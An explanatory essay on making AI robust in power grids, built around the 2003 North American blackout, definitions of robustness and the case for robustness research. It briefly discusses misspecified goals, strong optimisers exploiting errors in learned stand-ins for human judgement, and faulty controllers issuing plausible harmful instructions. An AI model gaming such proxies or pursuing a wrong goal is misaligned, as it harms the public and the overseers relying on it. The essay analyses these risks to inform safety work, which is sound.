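# Making advanced AI robust against catastrophic failures in critical infrastructure

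## How power grids fail, and what robustness means

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications, whose loss would quickly harm a whole society. Their operators have relied on computers for decades and now give a growing share of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), software that forecasts, recommends or acts, and that has usually learned to do so from data. Some researchers want the field of AI to put robustness first, because an error by software controlling a power grid could black out a region. Roughly, a system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when conditions turn bad. A more exact definition requires knowing how infrastructure fails, and the electricity grid is a well-documented case.

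### How a grid stays in balance

A grid connects generators to customers, whose combined demand engineers call load. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power over long distances, and local distribution lines deliver it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives two reasons why such a network is hard to run. First, nobody can store large amounts of electricity cheaply, so generators must produce it at the moment it is used. Large batteries have eased this problem since 2004 but have not removed it. Second, operators cannot direct alternating current down a chosen line as they would direct water with a valve. The current spreads over every available path, and more of it flows along paths with less impedance, which is the opposition a line offers to alternating current. When one line goes out of service, its power therefore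 shifts immediately to the others, whether or not they have room for it.

A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. The large generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and much of the rest of the world. If customers draw more power than the generators produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slows them down. If generation exceeds demand, they speed up. Small changes in frequency are normal, but large ones cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

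How fast the frequency moves follows from a short formula, the swing equation. Engineers describe a grid's store of rotational energy by the inertia constant H, the kinetic energy of the spinning machines at normal speed divided by their total power rating. H comes out in seconds, and it is the time for which the machines could deliver full power from their rotation alone. Kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, so a small fractional change in speed brings twice that fractional change in energy, and this puts the 2 in the formula:

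rate of frequency change = f0 × ΔP / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is the power imbalance as a fraction of the rating. Take a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds that suddenly loses 10% of its power. The frequency falls at 50 × 0.10 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second, and if nothing responds it reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. With half the inertia, it takes 0.8 seconds. In practice the fall slows, because governors start to raise the generators' output within that time and some motors draw less power as they slow. A person in a control room could hardly finish reading an alarm in 1.6 seconds, so the first response has to be automatic. If it is too weak, the next automatic step is under-frequency load shedding, which disconnects whole blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

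Grid operators also have to hold voltage steady, which is a more local problem. Motors, transformers and air conditioners need reactive power, the energy that alternating current moves in and out of their magnetic fields. Reactive power does not travel far on heavily loaded lines, so generators and capacitors near the customers have to supply it. If they can't supply enough, voltage drops. Delivering the same amount of power at a lower voltage takes more current, which heats the lines.

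### Relays, operators and the N-1 criterion

A fallen branch or a lightning strike can cause a short circuit that wrecks equipment before anyone could react. A protective relay guards against this damage by measuring current and voltage at one end of a line and opening a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second. Engineers then say that the line has tripped.

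The most common kind of relay, the impedance relay, divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so the quotient falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is to the relay. Each relay works in three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips it without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, as a backup in case another relay or breaker fails, and trips after one to two seconds. A very heavy load at low voltage also gives a low quotient, so a relay can trip a line when there is no fault.

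Operators in control rooms do the slower work of scheduling generators, adjusting voltages and comparing the flow on each line with its rating, the most it can carry before it overheats. A hot line stretches and sags towards whatever is beneath it. The operators' software collects measurements every few seconds and raises alarms. A program called a state estimator fits those measurements to a model of the grid, and contingency analysis then simulates what would happen if a given component failed. As a last resort, operators can shed load (disconnect some customers) by hand.

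The N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. If one of its N components fails without warning, the remaining N-1 must stay within their emergency ratings and keep the system stable. The rule applies again after every failure, so once a line is out, the operators must find the new worst single loss and adjust the system to withstand it. The North American policy in force in 2003 gave them 30 minutes to do this. A few areas, such as some dense cities, follow a stricter N-2 standard.

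### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The investigators traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 13:31 FirstEnergy lost a generating unit, Eastlake 5. Its staff did not run a contingency analysis afterwards, and did not routinely run them. At 14:02 a line belonging to another Ohio utility touched a tree and tripped. This had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, but it kept the regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), from monitoring FirstEnergy effectively. MISO's state estimator used a model that still included the tripped line, so the model did not match the measurements. MISO could not fully identify the trouble in Ohio until 16:04.

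The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed at about 14:14. It stalled while processing a single event, and incoming data overflowed its buffers. The main server went down at 14:41. A backup server took over as intended, but the stalled program was transferred to it too, and it failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. The computer staff received automatic pages, restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed it. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not check with the operators. Much of the system was still collecting good data and sending it to neighbouring companies. It did not alert the operators that the alarms had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

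Then the lines began to go. Three 345-kilovolt lines feeding the Cleveland area tripped in 36 minutes, each after touching a tree that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall:

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of rating |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of rating |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% of emergency rating |

None of the lines was overloaded, but after the first trip the system no longer met the N-1 criterion, because losing Hanna–Juniper or the Perry nuclear unit would now push other lines past their emergency limits. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this and did not know it needed to. American Electric Power, the utility to the south, called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had no alarm and saw no problem. The operator at the Perry plant called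 three times about voltage spikes. No one in the control room told the computer staff that the computer system was not updating until 15:42.

The power that the three lines had carried shifted to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines beneath them, and sixteen of these failed over the next half-hour. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis–Star, tripped, although it had not touched anything. The investigators' modelling put its current at 120% of its rating while the voltage at the Star end was 90.8% of normal, so the ratio of voltage to current was about a quarter lower than at rated load. This was low enough to fall inside zone 3, so the relay operated as set and disconnected a working line when northern Ohio most needed it.

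From there the cascade sustained itself. In a cascading failure, each component that fails overloads or disconnects others. In less than five minutes, thirteen more major lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays with similar settings. At 16:10:38 the last large link between Cleveland and the east, along the south shore of Lake Erie, opened. Power could now reach Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit only by the longer route through New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. Relays between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as they would to a fault. By 16:10:46 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid as an electrical island with too little generation, and it then broke into smaller islands. In Cleveland, automatic under-frequency shedding cut off about 1,750 megawatts of load, which was not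 enough to stop the fall in frequency.

By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The outage covered an area with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, and estimates of the cost in the United States alone range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The outage stopped spreading partly because power swings weaken with distance and partly because denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb them. Most of New England was disconnected from the failing grid but kept its power because it happened to have about as much generation as load.

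The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped would have averted the blackout. Its investigators saw no chance of preventing it after that, and they attributed much of the failure's speed to the relays. They estimated that without the zone 3 trips, the overloaded lines might have held for 20 or 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for someone to understand and act. This estimate is a judgement from simulation, and they concede that nobody can model exactly how long each line would have lasted. The broader finding, which does not depend on the estimate, is that the relays together spread the failure across eight states and a province even though each one correctly followed its own rule for protecting its line.

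### What AI does in grids now

The control-room program that failed in 2003 was ordinary software, in service since 1995. The programs now entering control rooms are a different kind of software, though most still do modest jobs. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, covers the main ones. The most established are forecasting models, which predict demand minutes to days ahead, down to a neighbourhood or a single building, and the output of wind and solar plants from the weather. Others replace slow simulations. Deep-learning models imitate conventional weather models with a fraction of the computing power, and faster grid models shorten the studies that a new power plant must pass before it may connect. In maintenance, storm forecasts help a utility decide which tree limbs to cut and where to station repair crews, and anomaly detectors detect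 faults in noisy measurements.

Grid operators have adopted AI unevenly. In an International Energy Agency survey reported by CSIS, 70% said they used it for asset management and planning and 54% for grid development, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to keep it in an advisory role. Because the survey counts companies, it gives little indication of how much of any grid depends on the software. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), suggests that adoption is somewhat further along. It reports that operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, though its source for this is an article by a grid-software company. It also describes VoltWrite, a generative AI service that a rural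 cooperative built for itself and now offers to others, and that field inspectors can use through augmented-reality glasses.

For safety, the important distinction is between software that advises people and software that controls equipment directly. A person who receives a forecast or recommendation can doubt it, compare it with something else or ignore it. In closed-loop control, the software sends its output straight to equipment, measures the result and acts again. Closed-loop control has gone furthest with batteries and flexible demand. A virtual power plant is a program that manages thousands or millions of small devices, such as home batteries, car chargers and thermostats, so that together they behave like one generator. It sends too many instructions for people to approve each one. Work on automated control also extends beyond household devices. As early as 2017, researchers were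 developing search algorithms meant to respond to equipment failures fast enough to prevent large blackouts.

Stewart and colleagues would base how much automation to allow on how serious the consequences could be. An AI that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, whereas one that takes protective action on its own may need a conventional fallback and a manual mode. The principle is sound but harder to apply than it looks, because small consequences add up. One thermostat has a negligible effect on the grid, but the US Department of Energy projects that virtual power plants, which coordinate many such devices, could meet 10 to 20% of peak load by 2030. If a bad update made a fleet of that size switch the wrong way all at once, the imbalance could be as large as the one in the 1.6-second worked example.

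Advice can also cause harm. In 2003 the operators' false picture of the grid was enough to let the blackout develop, without any computer disconnecting the first three lines by mistake. Advice can also come close to control, as newer line ratings show. These ratings limit how much power a line may carry, and they have traditionally been fixed, cautious numbers. AI tools now produce ratings that follow the weather, so that a line may carry more on a cool, windy day, when it sheds heat well. FirstEnergy assumed a wind of 1.9 metres per second when it calculated many of its emergency ratings, but on the afternoon of the blackout the wind near Akron was in places between zero and 0.6. A live rating could have accounted for the weaker wind. But if the program that schedules the generators automatically accepted a wrong live rating, it would overload a line without anyone having decided to.

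### Robustness against average performance

Developers usually judge a machine-learning system by its mean error or cost over a large set of typical cases. Robustness instead means that the system continues to behave acceptably across a stated range of errors, disturbances and attacks. Two formal definitions of robustness are common, and both use L(x), the harm that results when a system meets condition x.

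A worst-case definition requires that L(x) not exceed a limit c for any condition x in a set U. A probabilistic definition requires that the chance of exceeding the limit be at most some small number δ, written P(L(x) > c) ≤ δ.

Suppose one controller leaves 10 megawatt-hours of demand unserved every day. Another serves all demand on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and leaves 50,000 megawatt-hours unserved on the other. The second controller has the better average, 5 megawatt-hours a day against 10, but its worst day is 5,000 times as bad. A regulator who sets the limit c at 100 megawatt-hours and the accepted breach rate δ at one day in a thousand would pass both controllers. To fail the second, the regulator would have to set δ below one day in 10,000. Ten thousand days is about 27 years, so the people running the second controller might retire without seeing it fail.

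The N-1 criterion is a worst-case robustness requirement, decades older than the AI literature on robustness. It requires that after the loss of any one component from the present state, the rest of the grid stays stable and within emergency ratings. It needs no probabilities, which is a strength because probabilities of rare events are easy to get wrong. The three Ohio lines, for example, shared the heat, the still air, the rising load and one company's approach to tree trimming, so their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each line had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given afternoon, all three would fail together once in a billion afternoons. The investigators warn planners that several failures in one area are probably connected. N-1 does not guarantee that the grid will withstand a second failure if the first goes unnoticed.

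Good average performance can also work against robustness. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) points out that an optimiser treats its objective and constraints as correct. The best solution often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, where an error in the model does the most damage. For example, a program that schedules power at least cost will tend to load cheap lines up to their ratings, which leaves no margin for error if a rating is too high.

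### What robustness is not

Several neighbouring words get mixed up with this one. Reliability is about how consistently something works over time in the conditions it ordinarily meets. FirstEnergy's three lines had a good record on this score, with no sustained outage that anyone attributed to trees in 2001, 2002 or 2003 up to the day of the blackout. They were reliable and they were not robust to a hot afternoon without wind. (Grid engineers also use "reliability" for the whole business of keeping the lights on, and in that broader sense it includes much of what AI researchers mean by robustness.)

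Resilience is the ability of a whole system to limit damage and recover after something has failed. New England's survival as an electrical island is one example. Another is the use of "black start" generators, which can start without outside power and restore a blacked-out grid section by section. A society might reasonably prefer to spend on resilience, since it helps against failures that nobody listed beforehand.

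Security concerns deliberate attack. An attacker looks for the weak point, so a failure that would almost never occur by chance may become the likely one. The word "security" can be confusing in this field, because power engineers also call a grid "N-1 secure" when it can withstand the accidental loss of any single component.

Finally, alignment means that an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it actually want. A robust controller with the wrong goal could keep pursuing it through storms, sensor faults and cyberattacks, so its robustness would make things worse.

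These boundaries are conventions, and Dietterich defines robustness more broadly. He wants high-stakes AI systems to be robust to mistakes by their human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattack, errors in their models of the world, and aspects of the world that their models leave out. This includes security and much of alignment. His example of a misspecified goal is a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible, which could kill someone if the car followed the order literally.

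The list fits the events in Ohio well. The operator who dismissed his neighbour's calls made an error of the kind Dietterich has in mind. Wrong models were common. MISO's tool for monitoring key lines still counted Harding–Chamberlin as in service after it had tripped, and FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for Sammis–Star while its neighbours and the regional coordinators used 1,076. Unmodelled phenomena are the subtlest case. Power-flow software represents how lines connect, their impedance and their ratings, but not the trees near them. Everyone in the industry knew about trees, and FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year, but no simulation of the grid's weak points could have found a fourteen-year-old tree in the middle of a right-of-way.

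Dietterich calls the quantities that a model represents as uncertain "known unknowns" and whatever the model omits "unknown unknowns". More careful modelling does not eliminate unknown unknowns, because no one can list every condition an action needs to succeed (a car will not start with a potato in its tail pipe, for example) or every consequence of the action. A more complex model also needs more training data, so past some point adding detail makes a learned model worse.

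### A controller that always disconnects everyone

A controller that disconnects all customers in every situation is useless, but no line will overload under it, in any weather or after any combination of failures. If L(x) measures overload, this controller therefore meets the worst-case definition for any set U, however large.

The problem here is the chosen measure of harm, which left out the grid's purpose of supplying power, rather than the definition itself. If unserved demand counts as harm, the same controller gets the worst possible score on every ordinary day. If frequency counts too, the controller may also fail on that, because generators speed up when they suddenly have nobody to supply. So we learn very little from a claim that an AI system is robust unless we know which conditions it covers and what counts as acceptable within them. Almost any controller passes if the set of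 conditions U is too small, but if U includes every conceivable disaster, the only controllers that pass are ones that don't do the job.

A sensible requirement for a grid would have at least two parts. The grid should serve everyone in normal conditions and after any single failure, and in worse conditions it should disconnect only as many people as necessary to keep the rest supplied. The second part is hard for operators because they must deliberately cut off customers to prevent a disaster that has not yet happened. Shedding 1,500 megawatts in time, about 2.4% of the load in the area that lost power, would have prevented the 2003 blackout, but someone at FirstEnergy would have had to black out many homes and businesses, and nobody tried. One of the 46 recommendations of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was that governments shield operators from liability or retaliation when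 they shed load under approved guidelines.

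## The argument for making robustness a research priority

From 2015 on, some AI researchers argued that their field did not yet know how to build software that meets a requirement like this, that people were about to use AI in high-stakes work anyway, and that robustness therefore deserved more of the field's effort.

### How the argument developed

The broadest version came from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a body that supports research on safe AI. Their article grew out of a conference in 2015 and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They divided research on robustness into four areas, according to how a system can go wrong:

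- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

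Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is correct, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or ψ does not capture what people wanted. For example, a controller could come with a proof that it never loads a line above its rating. On 14 August 2003 that proof would have held for the Harding–Chamberlin line, which was carrying 44% of its rating when it sagged into a tree. This would have been a failure of validity, because the requirement did not cover contact with trees.

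Dietterich applied the argument to the power grid in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He gave the address in Phoenix on 14 February 2016, according to the profile *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), which also mentions a recommended grant of $200,000 for his work on the problem. He named five emerging uses in which errors could kill people or do enormous damage: self-driving cars, robotic surgery, automated stock trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons. He argued that AI was not yet robust enough for any of them, but he concluded only that autonomous weapons should not be deployed until strong guarantees existed. He saw both large benefits and large risks in using AI to control the grid, and called for research.

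The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) divided the worry about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, into five practical research problems. By 2019 the large AI companies had teams working on such questions. Pushmeet Kohli, who led one at DeepMind, discussed its work in an interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He did not see robustness as a separate subject, because every developer has to ask whether a system will work on cases it has not encountered before.

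*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the most explicit argument for making machine learning (ML) safety a leading research priority. It divides safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers wider hazards in how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks.

These writers differ in emphasis, but one can assemble their case, as it applies to infrastructure, from five premises:

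1. AI will gain authority over infrastructure.
2. Failure there can be catastrophic.
3. Learned systems fail in ways that ordinary engineering practice misses.
4. Companies will not solve the problem unprompted.
5. Research on it is tractable, and is worth more at the margin than its rivals.

An argument with five premises is weaker than it seems. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. Russell and colleagues partly answer this problem, though they were writing about the more distant prospect of AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. A modest investment in home insurance makes sense even if the house will probably never burn down, so a modest investment in robustness makes sense as long as the risk is not negligible. This is a good reason to spend something on robustness, but it does not show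 that robustness should come first.

### From advice to authority

Wind and solar power are one reason to expect AI to take on more of the grid's work. David Adkins, head of network innovation at the transmission company National Grid, says in an article by the trade publication Verdict that variable generation makes traditional forecasting and control less effective. The article also describes a growing gap, in the hundreds of megawatts, between older models' load forecasts and actual demand. The need for speed is another reason. Dietterich observed that automated stock trading is attractive because it is faster than people, and dangerous because nobody can check each trade. The same applies to a grid on which frequency can fall by half a hertz in less than a second.

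However, most of the AI that grid operators use today only gives advice, and some operators are adopting it very cautiously. California's grid operator, CAISO, is trying out a tool for repetitive validation and reporting work, and promises in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that anything further will require testing, review and executive approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking AI's Grid Modernization Potential* lists 14 uses of AI drawn from a US Department of Energy report, starting with planning tasks such as deciding which substations to upgrade, where an engineer has months to notice a mistake.

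Formal authority matters less, though, once people stop checking. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who cannot tell when to trust a model may defer to it too much and cede control. Software can then end up running the grid without any manager having decided that it should. Suppose a tool makes 50 recommendations in a shift and one in a thousand is dangerously wrong. An operator who accepts them all will get through about 19 shifts in 20 without a dangerous error, and will come to see checking as a waste of time.

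The premise is already true at the edges of the grid. Virtual power plants control customers' devices there, and RAND, an American research organisation, describes software that adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings by itself. The premise is still a forecast for the central control of transmission, and regulators could prevent it from coming true.

### How bad a failure could be

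The 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and most of the grid was back within days. The cost of a longer outage can be estimated only to an order of magnitude. If the average customer in 2003 lost power for one day and losses grow in proportion to time, an outage of the same size lasting two weeks would cost $56 billion to $140 billion. If the average in 2003 was two days, it would cost half as much. Actual losses would probably be higher, because a factory can make up one lost day more easily than fourteen, and a hospital can run its backup generator only while it can get fuel.

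People who warn of something worse than a blackout mean different things. The most immediate concern is that the failure would spread to other sectors. Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, a RAND economist and former energy executive, calls the grid "the network of all networks". Water pumps, mobile-phone masts, petrol stations and card payments all need electricity, and the crews who repair a grid need telephones and fuel. A long blackout would spread in this way whatever its cause, so the concern does not depend on any prediction about AI.

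Another concern is the scale of failures. Russell and colleagues expect failures of validity to do more harm as systems become more powerful and autonomous. Dietterich, writing about weapons, warned that a flaw copied across an entire robot force could be devastating. The same reasoning applies to a control program that many utilities buy from one supplier, because a single bug could cause failures in many places at once, which is beyond what the N-1 criterion covers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Prices recovered most of that loss the same day, but a grid that has shut down takes far longer to restart, and some of its equipment may be damaged.

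Some of these writers are also concerned about a permanent catastrophe for humanity. In a comment in the Alignment Newsletter, Dan Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had kept such risks implicit in 2021 to avoid needless dismissal, and that he considers robustness to rare events necessary for avoiding such a catastrophe. A later post by Hendrycks and a collaborator explains many of the same research areas in terms of these risks. The argument about infrastructure does not depend on this concern, because a regional blackout is harmful enough to make robustness a priority.

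A sceptic can fairly reply that none of this has happened. As far as public reporting shows, nobody had traced a large blackout to an AI system's decision by October 2026. An event in July 2026 that looks like a counterexample involved the electricity demand of data centres, which is a quite different way for AI to disturb a grid. On 22 July a high-voltage line failed in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the world. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that the data centres' protective systems detected the disturbance and moved more than 3 gigawatts of demand to backup power almost at once. This was about 3% of the load on PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and Washington. Lights flickered for roughly ten minutes across much of the eastern United States, but there was no widespread blackout.

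The trouble came from the electricity that computing consumes, not from a misjudgement by an AI system. The data centres' control systems did what their owners had set them to do, much as the relays did in 2003, but the combined effect harmed the grid. Switching to backup power can also help the grid if someone coordinates it. In October 2026 a US emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power if needed, as Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*.

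A clean record is more reassuring when there is more experience behind it. Suppose AI had directly controlled large grids for a total of 100 grid-years without a disaster, and each year carried the same independent risk. The data would still be compatible with a risk of about 3% a year, because at that rate 100 grid-years would pass without a disaster about one time in 20. Learned software has nothing like that much history of closed-loop control over whole transmission grids. The clean record is evidence that cautious, advisory use has gone well, but it is little evidence about the use that worries Dietterich.

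### Failures that ordinary checks miss

Engineers have long made dangerous machines acceptably safe, so anyone arguing for robustness research must explain why existing methods would fall short for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons. In ordinary software, a person writes the instructions, and another person can find and correct a faulty line. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and no short patch will remove an error. Engineers also cannot divide the network neatly into parts to check separately. Developers test it case by case, which gives little assurance about the untested cases in between.

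A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples, even before accounting for changes in weather or demand. The cascade in Ohio began with a triple failure. The number of combinations is less of a concern for a conventional simulation, because the physics of current is the same in all of them. A learned model may have learned the physics, or only a pattern that resembles it on the training data. As Kohli describes the difficulty, examples specify only part of what people want from a system. He mentions a well-known failure in which a highly accurate image classifier calls a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture.

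Dietterich's team found a less famous and perhaps more worrying failure when they tested classifiers on categories of object that were absent from the training data. Kumar reports that as the training data grew, a standard method called a random forest became more confident that the unfamiliar objects belonged to familiar categories. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs behaved similarly when the team showed it figures from a computer game. Collecting more data is the usual remedy for a poor model, but here it made the mistake harder to notice. The experiments show that a model can perform well on familiar cases and still have misplaced confidence on new ones. However, they were small experiments from 2016 with image and category data, so they don't predict how a modern grid model would behave.

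For a grid, unfamiliar situations matter most. RAND is concerned that an AI could act erratically in a natural disaster that its training data hardly covered, and that people might not be able to understand why. Knuckey, writing in the trade press, fears that the industry will import "stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism".

One can object that ordinary software does all this too. FirstEnergy's alarm program, for example, contained no machine learning. Kohli himself said that ordinary programs have the same underlying problem, though the type and scale of the complexity differ. He was responding to the interviewer's suggestion that old software at least crashed visibly, while learned systems carry on doing the wrong thing. Engineers also know how to work with parts they do not trust. The N-1 criterion applies regardless of why a component failed, so perhaps they could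 treat an AI controller as one more component that might fail.

This would work well if the controller failed by switching off, but a faulty controller might instead stay in service and send plausible but harmful instructions to many healthy components. Russell and colleagues add that programmers can define correct behaviour for traditional software in terms of a machine they know completely, whereas an AI system acts in an environment its designer knows only in part. The premise therefore holds only in part, because ordinary practice catches some failures of learned systems, and a conventional limit on what the controller may do could catch quite a few of those it misses.

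### Seat belts, bridges and other people's losses

Kohli gives the best reasons to think that the companies selling these systems would fix them anyway. He rejects the view that safety work is a tax on the real business of building AI, and compares it to wearing a seat belt on a drive around the world. The belt hardly matters for one kilometre, but the drivers who finish the whole trip will tend to be the ones who wore it. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a serious crash is one in 100,000 per kilometre, the risk over 40,000 kilometres is about 33%. Risk accumulates in the same way for a company that wants its software to run for years in millions of places.

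The interviewer also compared AI systems to bridges, and Kohli accepted the comparison. Nobody employs one team to build a bridge and another to stop it falling down, because staying up is part of what a bridge has to do. In the same way, an AI system that does not reliably do what people want is unfinished, rather than a good system with a safety problem. Kohli worked for a developer and had some interest in saying that safety and commercial success go together, but the point is serious. It supports doing robustness research but weakens the case for giving it special priority, since developers would have to do it to sell anything.

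Most of the loss from a blackout falls on people other than the company responsible, which weakens the company's incentive to prevent one. Suppose a safeguard would remove a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $10 billion blackout. It would be worth $10 million a year to society. If the company would bear only 5% of the damage, the safeguard would be worth $500,000 a year to the company, which would have no financial reason to pay more than that. Similarly, FirstEnergy kept the savings from inadequate tree trimming, while the losses from the 2003 blackout it contributed to were spread over eight states and a Canadian province.

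Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to make systems partly robust, because customers notice frequent failures, but much weaker reasons to prepare for events outside anyone's experience. Their main example of competition overriding safety is Boeing's 737 MAX. They say Boeing put pressure on inspectors and accepted unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, and that two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They add that robust regulation almost always comes after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or fear of foreign competitors may delay it further.

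The Boeing case is good evidence that a company with strong commercial reasons to build safe products can fail to do so. It is weaker evidence that companies generally fail, since the same industry usually makes flying very safe. Lawsuits can even discourage companies from making safer products. Russell and colleagues joke that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Utilities are more demanding customers than most, and they answer to regulators. But RAND expects energy companies to come under tremendous pressure to use AI to cut costs.

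The case for outside support depends on the kind of robustness work. Developers will probably pay for the ordinary reliability that sells a product. They have less reason to pay for protection against a once-in-a-century event, or for test methods that every competitor could use for free. Hendrycks and colleagues see public research as a way to change these incentives, because ready-made safety techniques make safe systems cheaper to build and let regulators set higher standards.

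### What else the money could buy

Robustness research is worth funding only if it has a chance of succeeding. Kohli took encouragement from ordinary software. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers have good tools that settle the question for many programs they care about. Windows once crashed so often that its blue error screen became famous, and decades of testing and formal methods made such crashes rare. By 2018, according to Kumar's profile, Dietterich's group had a method that can detect 99% of unfamiliar objects with high probability, given a representative sample and a safe upper estimate of how many unfamiliar objects the sample contains. That estimate would be hard to get for rare grid emergencies, so the result is encouraging but not directly usable.

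There is also an argument for starting the work early. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, though this figure is for engineered systems in general. The internet began as an academic tool, designed without security in mind, and people have been patching it ever since. Starting early also gives other researchers time to find flaws in new ideas. In the nineteenth century, a published proof of the four-colour theorem stood for years before anyone found the flaw. However, early research can also aim at the wrong target, since methods designed for the systems of 2016 may not fit those of 2026.

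Even if robustness research is tractable, it competes with other research priorities. Alignment is an obvious one, since robustness only makes a controller with the wrong goal more dangerous. Someone who expects misaligned goals to cause the largest disasters could reasonably want the next researcher to work on those. But the two subjects overlap. Developers often train a system against a learned stand-in for human judgement, and a strong optimiser will find the errors in that stand-in. Hendrycks therefore argues in his newsletter comment that such stand-ins must be robust to the systems optimising against them. Russell and colleagues include badly specified goals in their definition of robustness research, as failures of validity, but this does not tell a funder how to divide money between the two subjects.

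Replacing ageing equipment is a stronger competing priority, at least for the grid. RAND notes that much of the American grid dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid* (Arciniegas Rueda and van Soest, 2024) calls outdated infrastructure one of the biggest hurdles to using AI there. New lines, better relays and trimmed trees help against every cause of failure, including faulty AI. A utility with a limited budget should probably pay for those first. Nothing about the 2003 blackout, which began in Ohio, suggests that the state's grid needed a breakthrough in machine learning.

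But a utility's budget and an AI researcher's time are not interchangeable. A grant of $200,000 would replace a negligible part of a transmission network, and an expert in neural networks can contribute little to clearing trees near power lines. The premise is most convincing as advice to the field of AI about its own work, where the alternative is usually research that makes systems more capable. It is much less convincing as advice to a government deciding how to prevent blackouts. Even within AI, the claim that robustness is worth more than other research rests on judgement, because no one can measure how much an extra million dollars of research lowers the risk.

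### The cost of waiting

Demanding robustness can also do harm if it keeps useful systems out of service. RAND's researchers estimated how much AI could help a strained grid by modelling one very cold week in Europe, when heating demand left little power to spare. Software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Software that shifts demand to other hours hardly changed prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing.

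The gain in reserves is the more important result because a grid relies on its reserves when something breaks. An overcautious regulator who banned the building software could therefore make a blackout more likely. But the results come from a model of a single week chosen for its severity, so nobody should expect a 10% saving all year. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda et al., 2024) also found that combining several applications did not necessarily improve every outcome.

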